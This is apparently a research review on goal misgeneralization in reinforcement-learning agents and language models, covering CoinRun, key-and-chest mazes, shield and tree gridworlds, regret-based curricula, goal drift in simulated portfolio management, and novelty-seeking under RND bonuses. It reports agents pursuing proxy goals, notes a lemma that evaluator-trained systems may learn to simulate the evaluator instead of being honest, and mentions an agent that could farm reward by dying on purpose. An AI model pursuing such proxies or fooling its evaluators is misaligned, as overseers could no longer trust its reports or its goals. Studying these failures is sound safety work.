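An agent can end up in a corner without pursuing it. One check is to score the agent on the proxy goal as well as the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports such a check on distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal earns less of the intended reward than pursuing the intended goal. Agents that did badly on the intended goal in these levels still earned return on the proxy, even though training had never used the proxy as a reward, so they had kept their skills but used them for something else.

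Langosco and colleagues use a formal test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to rule out incompetence. The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by its goals. A falling stone's path is easier to predict from physics than by supposing the stone wants to reach the ground. A program that plays Go well is easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its weights. *Agents and Devices* turns the choice between these explanations into a comparison of probabilities.

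They call a system a device if it simply responds to its immediate situation. In their grid world, a device is a table that lists a move for each combination of the last move and the type of cell in front. An agent, in their sense, has a goal square, takes one of the best moves towards it with probability 1 − ε, and takes some other move with probability ε. The method averages over many possible devices to get p_dev, the probability of the observed path if a device produced it. It averages over goals and values of ε to get p_agt, the same probability for an agent. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

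P(agent | path) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

Suppose something moves nine steps in a straight line towards a goal, always with an empty cell in front of it. Under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the probability of this path is 6/(10 × 11 × 12), or 1/220, if the thing is a device, and 1/10 if it is pursuing that particular goal. If the goal is one of four equally likely candidates, and we count only that goal, p_agt is 1/40 and the probability that the thing is an agent is about 0.85. With 400 candidates, p_agt drops to 1/4,000 and the probability of an agent to about 0.05.

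The path is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends partly on which goals the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. A straight line is also a weak test, because a simple reflex explains it well. In their example, a system that follows walls might seem to have the goal of avoiding them, but the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts its path better than any of the goals they considered.

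Langosco and colleagues applied the measure to four kinds of path in a 20 × 20 grid. A smaller negative log-probability means a better explanation:

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the path crosses one memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
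| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure separates the second row from the third, as hoped. But it classifies the random path as a device's by only a small margin, because neither explanation predicts random moves well.

However, Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule, not with a trained network, and designed the second kind to match what their maze agents had done. A path that takes the shortest route to a fixed square is goal-directed by construction, so the figures show that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not that the CoinRun agent passes the test. A run to the right across a platform level is closer to the straight line above than to a route through a maze.

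Even a pass would be weak evidence about what happens inside the network. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that the behaviour can be seen as solving some other task, and that the system could learn the intended one with a little tuning. They state explicitly that it does not require an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

### Was going right ever a means?

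Langosco and colleagues group the CoinRun agent with the cheese maze agent, as agents that learned to pursue a direction or a location. They do not present CoinRun as a case of a means that became an end, and they use the label "instrumental goals" only for their experiment with keys and chests.

This classification is arguably too cautious. In every training level, the agent had to go right to get the coin, so every coin reinforced going right. The yellow of the line, by contrast, merely came with the reward. When the coin was moved, going further right stopped being useful once the agent drew level with it, yet the agent carried on past a reward it could have had. The motivation drift that Herd and colleagues describe would produce the same behaviour, since they expect whatever reliably predicts reward to become rewarding in itself.

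*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adds a theorem to this argument. The paper scores a policy by how well its decisions can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising a particular variable. It proves that if decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the policy scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate as for pursuing the target. For example, if the door in the key maze opened by itself as soon as the agent held the key, an agent that appeared intent on opening the door would appear at least as intent on holding the key. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediates pseudo-terminal goals, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish them from final goals. On this view, the CoinRun agent's run to the right looked like a means during training only because observers knew what the designers wanted, and moving the coin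 showed that the agent was treating the run as an end.

These experiments show that the CoinRun agent behaves as a terminalized agent would. But terminalization means that the agent first goes right because of the coin and later goes right regardless. The experiments don't show the first stage, and some evidence suggests that the finished agent did not represent the coin.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way, then trained a second network to decide when to hand control to an expert. When given the screen as input, the second network called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When given only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without. In that case it seemed to be reacting to ledges,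 where the expert's help with jumps was useful, rather than to coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence. If they are right, the agent cannot have been going right in order to reach the coin, at least by the end of training.

The evidence is indirect because those features come from the network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers may have contained information about the coin. The conclusion is also somewhat at odds with the 2022 finding that agents missed visible coins less often than the baseline predicted. But a weak response to coins would not show that the agent had once pursued them.

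The training levels could not have shown such a change anyway. "Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every level, so training never tested whether the agent would keep going right after that stopped earning reward. The agent could have learned "go right" from the start, which is the simpler explanation. Moving right also never earned a reward of its own, so the result is not direct evidence about *rewarded* subgoals.

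It also means little that the behaviour lasted through the test, because the network had stopped learning by then. The LessWrong post *discovering agents* discusses a definition under which a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. Most reinforcement-learning agents would also not change their policy unless they were retrained.

Copies of the agent saved earlier in training would provide better evidence, as they would in the key maze. If the earliest competent copies ran past moved coins, the agent probably never went right as a means of reaching the coin.

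## Tests where the means outlast their use: keys, shields and trees

Whether going right was ever a means in CoinRun is debatable. A key that opens a chest is more clearly a means, because no chest opens without one. Two experiments from 2022 trained agents to use an object like this, then tested them where they had no use for more of it. A third followed an agent that kept learning while it used up the trees it depended on.

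### Keys left over

Langosco and colleagues adapted a Procgen maze game called Heist to build Keys and Chests, following a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for picking up keys.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

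In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while chests stayed shut. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". This goal works well in training, where chests are plentiful and keys are harder to get.

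The agent already had the keys shown in the corner, so a desire to possess keys would not explain why it tried to reach them. It seems to have learned to approach anything on the screen that looks like a key, which is closer to a visual trigger than to a preference for holding keys. In training it could usually use a key soon after finding it, so the display probably rarely showed several at once, and the network had little chance to learn that the displayed keys were out of reach.

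Langosco and colleagues describe the key collecting routine and the chase after the pictures as occasional, but they don't give rates for either, as they do for the yellow gem (89%). They also report that the average return was much lower in the test levels than in training. If the return is a plain sum of rewards, collecting surplus keys would not lower it by itself, because an agent that fetches every key and then opens every chest still gets the full amount. Some of the shortfall must then have another cause, perhaps episodes that ran out of time, the chase after the pictures, or test levels with fewer chests to open.

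### What a useless key costs

Suppose the agent has a key and is ten steps from the last chest, which gives a reward of 1. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so going straight to the chest gives a return of 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. If the agent first picks up three useless keys, at steps 20, 40 and 60, and reaches the chest at step 70, the return is 0.999⁷⁰, or about 0.932. The detour lowers the return by 0.058, or roughly 6%.

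At a discount factor of 0.99, the same detour would cut the return from 0.904 to 0.495, but at the agent's actual discount factor it cuts the return by only about 0.058. An agent that valued each key pickup at 0.02, a fiftieth of a chest, would gain about as much from the keys as it lost, since 0.02 × (0.980 + 0.961 + 0.942) is also about 0.058. The detour is therefore consistent with a very slight preference for keys. Even if some training levels had contained surplus keys, the reward would have only weakly discouraged collecting them. Chasing the pictures is a much worse mistake, because it can make the agent miss the chest entirely.

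### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues put an agent on a 14 × 14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield when it is caught, it loses nothing, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no reward. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

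Agents were trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then all tested on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which steps on some by accident.

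The 25-step agents failed only partially. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the short episodes, from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present, and place these agents in the middle. They trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight over 100 test episodes each, so the difference does not depend on one unusual network.

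In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, a page of exchanges from the Alignment Forum, Kaufmann asked how much "coaxing" the examples had needed. Rohin Shah replied, from memory, that his team had wanted this mechanism from the beginning and had adjusted the game quite a bit to get clean results. In one early version, the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but shows little about how often it would happen in an unadjusted game.

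Another of Shah and colleagues' examples needed no adjustment. It used an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, often alongside a partner that knew the order. Following the partner was a good way to find the order, but earned no reward itself. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. The agent had also been trained on an extra task, predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner unusually prominent in the network's representations.

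### Trees that run out

The third game differs in two ways. The agent never stops learning, and the act it overdoes is the one that earns the reward. It lives on a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten trees and receives 1 for each tree it chops down. When n trees are left, a new one appears with probability

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log(11)).

If this applies at every step, the chance of a new tree is about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The intended behaviour is to chop less when trees are scarce, so that they grow back quickly.

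At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped trees, so the grid was usually full. Every improvement in chopping raised its reward, and it had not yet seen any harm from chopping fast. As it got better, it cleared most of its grids completely. Shah and colleagues report "a long period of near-zero reward" before it learned to spare the last few trees. The trees then recovered, and the agent ended up chopping readily only when seven or more were standing.

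So the behaviour does correct itself. Shah and colleagues don't state in their text how many steps this takes, but the formula gives some idea of the scale. In an empty grid, the next tree takes a million steps on average to appear. The agent was learning from 256 grids at once, so if all of them were empty, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, and the agent could undo the recovery by chopping it down. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero. The trees died out there too, and the agent never recovered, because no action could then earn it a reward.

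Clearing the grid would make sense only for an agent that discounted the future very heavily. Starting from one tree, the grid takes about 38 steps on average to reach seven. The agent could then harvest about 0.26 trees per step indefinitely. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting and then harvesting this way is worth roughly 18 at the start, compared with 1 for chopping the last tree.

Shah and colleagues show a single run and report the same pattern with other seeds. They did not release the code. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes a course project that rebuilt the game with more detailed graphics and a different training algorithm. Its author got an agent to start chopping trees but had not yet tried the long run needed to reproduce the over-harvesting.

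A reader in the thread *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* objected that these are failures of capability. On this view, the shield agent fails because it cannot learn from the change in its surroundings, and the tree agent succeeds, since a simple learner has to make a mistake once to learn from it. The objection seems stronger for the trees. The shield agent could already collect apples but collected fewer than it should have, whereas the tree agent had hardly ever seen a sparse grid, and there is no sign that it knew how to harvest sustainably before the crash. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that a little tuning would have been enough, which is hard to claim given the tree agent's long recovery, although much of that delay came from waiting for trees to grow.

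The delay is also weak evidence of how long a key would remain a terminal goal. In the key maze, the agent gets evidence against the detour whenever it happens to take the direct route to the door, whereas the tree agent had to wait for trees to grow back before it could get comparable evidence.

### How close this comes to terminalization

Keys and shields are better candidates than the moved coin for a subgoal that has become a goal. In both games, the object caused the later success, and the agents kept pursuing it after it had stopped helping. They also kept responding to the real source of reward. The key collector opened chests and the shield collector ate apples, whereas the CoinRun agent may not have represented the coin at all. Pursuing both the means and the end, but giving the means too much weight, is much closer to the usual picture of such a subgoal.

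The tree example fits this pattern less well, because the designers always rewarded chopping itself and the agent's mistake was chopping at the wrong times.

None of these experiments rewarded the means directly, though the later chest reward still strengthens the tendency to fetch keys. The results therefore cannot show whether rewarding keys directly would have made that tendency stronger or harder to remove.

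A more serious problem is that the agents had little or no reason to learn to recognize when keys or shields were useless. The key agent never trained with surplus keys, and the shield agent rarely trained without monsters. The key agent's policy may have been "collect keys and sometimes visit chests" from the start, as with "go right" in CoinRun.

Another of Shah and colleagues' examples shows how easily a system can pick up this kind of rule, even without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asks for each unknown before answering. Asking was useful in every example. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked for the value of 6.

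Later work with language models uses instructions to supply the missing first stage. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. In one setting, the overall goal was to reduce carbon emissions, but the instructions told the model to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a target. The model then had to switch back and sell its high-emission shares. They measured how many of the wrong shares the model bought and how many it failed to sell, compared with a model that had pursued the emissions goal throughout. All four models drifted further from the original goal after longer profit phases, though by very different amounts.

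The instructions said what the means was for, so it clearly began as a means. However, the models' weights never changed, so this is persistence within one long session, not a goal that training instilled. A model also had to check the fund's value to learn that the profit phase was over, and might have failed to switch because it had not noticed. Arike and colleagues link the drift to a growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as the session gets longer, which is closer to habit than to a new goal. The four models are also old now. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), the successor to *Technical Report*, found that newer models held to their goal well under pressure to abandon it, but often drifted when their session began with the record of a weaker model that had already drifted.

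For a trained game player, an experimenter would have to build the first stage into the levels. The agent would train on a mix of levels, some with scarce keys and some with surplus keys, until it reliably left surplus keys alone. It would then train only on levels where keys are scarce, while the experimenter tested saved copies on surplus levels. A second agent would stay on the original mix for the same number of steps. If only the first agent went back to collecting useless keys, "collect keys" could not have been its policy all along. It might still have forgotten how to recognise a surplus, since nothing in the second stage required it to. A few updates on surplus levels would show how quickly it returned to leaving extra keys alone. A third agent could train like the first, but with a small reward for each key during the second stage. Comparing it with the first agent would show whether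 rewarding key collection directly makes the change more likely.

Two simpler checks would help interpret the original result. Hiding the inventory would remove the pictures that distracted the agent. A level with one chest, a key already in hand and no other keys would show whether the agent can go straight to a chest when nothing else attracts it.

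## Experiments that vary the training levels

The original key collector may have had no reason to leave surplus keys alone. Researchers can check this by adding levels in which the proxy goal fails and counting how many it takes to change what the agent learns. If a few are enough, the original failure probably came from a gap in the training levels.

### A few misplaced coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly instead of at the end of the level. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the last 20% of the level. Agents trained this way could collect coins placed anywhere.

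The proxy lasted longer in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner, and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, the agent did better on fully random mazes, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

This probably depends on how much an agent loses by following the proxy in each level, as well as on how many levels contradict the proxy. Even a small region contradicts "go to the corner" in most levels. If the region is a square three cells wide, eight of its nine cells lie outside the corner. But an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese and loses little time. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps over a coin near the end and continues to the wall may get no reward.

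### Regret, and what rare levels can teach

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, gives a theory of such training mixes and tests it in three games. Its central quantity is regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there. If V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, the regret is

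G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

If the best policy earns 0.95 in a maze and the agent earns 0.15, the agent's regret is 0.8. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns 0, so every policy has a regret of 0.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is C-distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C. The definition requires only one such policy because proxy-optimal policies can behave very differently from each other. For example, if walls cut off the corner, all policies are equally good at reaching it, including those that fetch the cheese.

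Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorems cover every policy within some slack ε of it. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and the share in deployment is β. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best average training return pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and loses more than βC of the intended return there. Such a policy stays within ε in training because it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

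For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and pursuing the proxy gives a loss of 0.8 in each. The average training loss is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If training gets within 0.02 of the optimum, it may well stop at this policy. In a deployment where 90% of levels are distinguishing, the same policy has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

When the proxy policy scores closer to the optimum on distinguishing levels, even a larger share of those levels may not be enough. If it scores only 0.1 below the optimum on each one, its average stays within 0.02 of the optimum until those levels make up 20% of the mix. This fits the maze result, where many levels penalized the proxy, but each only slightly.

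The theorem shows that a bad policy can appear nearly optimal, but not that training will find one. Whether it does depends on which rules the network learns most easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a similar lemma, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralization. The main application is to honesty, where a system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

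### Letting an adversary choose

The second theorem replaces the fixed mix with an adversary that picks whichever levels give the current policy the most regret. Training then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret,

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where Λ can be any distribution over the available levels. Any policy within ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

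This works because the minimum is zero, since a policy that can see the whole level can, in principle, play each one optimally. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level. The proxy policy in the example has regret of 0.8 in distinguishing levels, so a slack of 0.02 rules it out, even if such levels make up only a millionth of the original mix.

In practice, the adversary has to find those levels. If the regret it finds falls short of the true maximum by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels, which is where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake. If the agent sees only part of each level, even the best policy may have some regret, which weakens the guarantee further.

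An adversary that minimises return instead of maximising regret does much worse. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried one in their version of the cheese maze, about 80% of the mazes it stored had cheese the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary levels.

### Three ways to supply the levels

The experiments compare three training methods. The standard one, domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed mix at the start of each training cycle. The agent then plays 256 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps each, and training updates the policy on that experience.

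Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two thirds of its cycles, it draws new levels from the same fixed mix and lets the agent play them without training. It estimates the agent's regret on each level and stores those with the highest regret. In the other third, it picks levels from the store, favouring high regret, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates. Once the agent masters a level, the regret for that level falls and other levels replace it. The method can repeat a rare level many times, but only after the mix has produced it.

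After each round of training on stored levels, ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also makes copies of them with 12 small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It keeps the copies in which the agent's regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could turn a single distinguishing level into many similar ones.

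Both replay methods need to estimate regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. One estimator subtracts the agent's latest average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The other calculates the best return exactly. In a cheese maze with a shortest path of d steps, this is γᵈ⁻¹. For keys and chests, it means checking 21,600 orders of collection. Few realistic tasks allow such a calculation, but it shows how the methods would perform with a much better estimator.

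### How many counterexamples the agents needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on 13 × 13 mazes:

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed under domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
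| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. Below the thresholds in the table, agents still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones.

A 10% threshold requires a large number of distinguishing levels. If each of the 256 parallel games gets a new level every cycle, an agent plays about 1.56 million mazes in 200 million steps. With 1% distinguishing levels, roughly 15,600 of those mazes had the cheese placed at random, usually away from the corner, and domain randomization still produced agents that went to the corner. So a complete lack of counterexamples can't fully explain this behavior. Another possible explanation, based on the theorem, is that an agent that ignores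 all of them loses at most 1% of the possible return.

The exact thresholds are less informative because they depend on how the researchers built the games. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. The researchers marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six to encourage the network to rely on the dish. When they used one grid for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares of distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, a 2% share was enough, and Langosco and colleagues did not try a smaller nonzero share.

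The rebuilt Keys and Chests is the most relevant to terminalization. In the 2022 version, the agent sometimes chased the pictures of keys it was already carrying. The rebuilt game shows carried keys in a separate grid from uncollected ones, so the network can easily tell them apart. Agents trained on few distinguishing levels still gathered too many keys, judging by the average number they carried, so visual confusion between carried and uncollected keys is a less likely explanation here.

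However, training provided only a weak incentive to correct this. With the same discount factor as in 2022, a 60-step detour before the last chest again lowers the agent's discounted reward by only about 0.058. If 1% of levels have surplus keys and the agent makes one such detour in each, it loses an average of about 0.0006 per level across the whole mix, while it can earn up to about 3. The actual incentive is somewhat stronger because an episode lasts at most 128 steps, so a long detour can leave the agent too little time to reach a chest. In some supposedly distinguishing levels, collecting the extra keys doesn't reduce the reward at all, for instance when they lie on the shortest route to the chests.

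Choosing levels by regret usually helped a great deal. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. When there were none, it needed edits that could create them. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, because the agent also had to play levels it did not learn from.

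The change from proxy to intended goal was also gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from Cheese in the Corner on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or a stronger method succeeded at more of the positions but still failed at some. An agent can apparently seek the cheese in one part of a maze and ignore it in another, so there may be no single answer to which goal it "really" has.

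### When the regret estimate hides the mistake

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimator relies on the agent having achieved a high return in the level at some point, which is unlikely to happen by chance with only three chests.

Suppose the best possible return in a level with surplus keys is 2.9, but the agent always makes detours and earns 2.5. Its true regret is 0.4, but its estimated regret is zero because it has never done better. In an ordinary level with ten chests, its return might vary from 1.5 to 2.7 depending on which way it turns. If its latest average is 2.1, the estimated regret is 0.6, the gap between that average and its best return. The adversary will keep the ordinary level and discard the one with surplus keys, even though training on it could correct the agent.

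ACCEL makes this worse by filling its store with edited copies of the levels it wrongly favours. Domain randomization is less selective, but it keeps supplying distinguishing levels at a fixed rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this explanation, which fits their finding that the adversary did not increase the share of distinguishing levels in this game when it had to estimate regret.

This is a serious weakness for detecting terminalized subgoals in particular. An agent that consistently pursues a useless key never earns the reward it could have earned by ignoring the key. An estimator based on the agent's own best result therefore detects the mistake less well the more consistently the agent makes it.

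Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, try to fix the estimator. They point out that the hardest levels rarely produce a high return to compare against. Their method instead uses the critic's predictions during a run. If the critic's highest predicted return is 0.8 and the agent ends up with 0.2, the method treats the gap of 0.6 as approximate regret, even if the agent has never earned more than 0.2 on that level. A critic that predicts returns that are too high could give impossible levels high scores, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved.

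They report that their estimator outperformed earlier ones in every method they tried, but they measured whether agents could solve difficult levels, not which goals the agents pursued. It isn't clear that the estimator would detect an agent that detours to collect keys. The critic has learned from the same levels as the actor, and if it also overvalues keys, its prediction may stay high throughout the detour.

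*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) avoids estimating regret by choosing levels for learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. Learnability is usually scored as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. If a corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese by chance in 10% of distinguishing mazes, those mazes would score 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for ordinary mazes that it solves 99% of the time. The score would therefore favour the right levels. But an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest always succeeds, so its surplus-key levels would score zero.

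### Preventing a proxy and dislodging one

If a modest share of counterexamples is enough to displace a proxy, the proxy looks more like a result of underdetermined learning than a fixed attachment. When the training levels barely distinguish two goals, the network learns whichever is easier, and levels that distinguish them more clearly change the outcome. This explanation applies to keys as well as corners, and it doesn't require keys to have changed from a means into an end.

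However, the agents in these experiments encountered the distinguishing levels throughout training, so the thresholds show how much counter-evidence prevents an agent from learning a proxy. Removing a proxy that the agent has already learned could take much more.

In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization still produced goal misgeneralization after 200 million steps. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued training with the same mix of levels and the same rewards, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy goal, the dish.

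This makes it less likely that learned proxies become permanent, but it took a lot of training. With even fewer distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The results are also averages over only three agents per setting. They may not carry over to a real means, such as a key, because the dish was only a marker for the cheese.

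The replay methods could provide a further test, because they change the levels as the agent learns. Once an agent stops misgeneralizing, its regret in distinguishing levels falls, and those levels may leave the store. If the agent then started pursuing the proxy again, this would suggest that the old tendency had persisted while the agent was behaving correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the share of distinguishing levels averaged over training, which cannot show whether this happened.

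Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in stages directly. They trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained for another 3 million steps with a different object as the goal. Brown and Young then had each of 108 agents choose between two objects in 276 pairings, with 100 mazes per pairing. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairings.

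After the second stage, agents still valued the first goal's features, even those that the second goal did not share. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the weights of the current goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. In a simplified version, suppose the level is 4 and all weights start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies 2, so training adds only 1 each to red and ring. The final weights are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring. Given a black cross and a black ring, this agent would tend to choose the cross, although its latest training rewarded rings.

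The order of the stages mattered less than this example suggests. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' preferences almost as well. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, though they compared many sequences.

This is closer to a rewarded subgoal than the corner or the dish, because the first object earned a reward that later stopped. But it was the whole task in the first stage, not a step towards something else. In the basic two-stage training, the first object was also absent from the second stage, so the agent lost nothing by still valuing it and the preference could easily last.

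A stronger test would combine the two approaches. An experimenter could train agents only on levels with scarce keys until they reliably collected every key, then switch to a mix in which 10% of levels had surplus keys. Other agents would train on that mix from the start. If the first group needed many more surplus levels before it stopped collecting useless keys, its earlier training would have made the proxy harder to remove.

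## Agents that keep seeking novelty while the bonus is paid

Some agents trained with an exploration bonus drift away from their task and spend their time on whatever is new. As long as new states still earn the bonus, the reward favours this behaviour, so it doesn't show that exploring, which the designer wanted only as a means, has become an end for the agent. How long new states earn the bonus depends on how the training system computes it, and with some methods the bonus continues indefinitely.

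### How random network distillation works

Much of the evidence concerns one bonus, random network distillation (RND). *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for Atari games where rewards are so rare that agents hardly find any with ordinary training.

RND uses two extra networks. The first, the target, starts with random weights and keeps them. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The numbers mean nothing in particular, but the same screen always gives the same ones. The second network, the predictor, receives the same screen and produces a guess f̂(x). The bonus is the squared distance between the two,

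i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

Training adjusts the predictor to shrink this distance on the screens the agent has visited, so its predictions become accurate for familiar screens but stay poor for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

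Predicting the next screen is a more obvious way to measure novelty than predicting random numbers, as RND does, but chance can keep the prediction error high even in familiar places. In these experiments, the game controller sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which stops agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Suppose this happens a quarter of the time. An agent at the edge of a room then can't know whether its next step will take it into the room beyond. The best forecast is a weighted average of the two possible screens, and its expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, times the squared distance between them. More data can't reduce this error. RND's predictor receives the screen the agent actually reached, so its error falls as both rooms become familiar.

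Burda and colleagues compared the two methods by changing only what the predictor had to predict. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the next-screen bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The doorway gave it a bonus that could not fade, so this behavior doesn't show that the agent had come to value doorways in themselves. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent, 2,497 for an agent with no bonus, and 4,753 for human players.

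In RND, Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's bonus returns vary, to keep the bonus on a similar scale in every game. They describe the bonus as disappearing over time, but this division probably slows its disappearance. If the raw prediction errors and the estimate both fell tenfold, for example, the bonus would not change.

They also treat death differently for the two kinds of reward. The critic has two outputs, one for future task reward and one for future bonuses. The task output stops counting at "game over", while the bonus output keeps counting into the next game. They reason that a curious player who dies while trying to reach a secret room loses only the time it takes to get back there. If the task output also kept counting, the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

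### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that the RND agent often settled into odd behaviour once it had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They give no rates, so it isn't clear how much of its time the agent spent this way.

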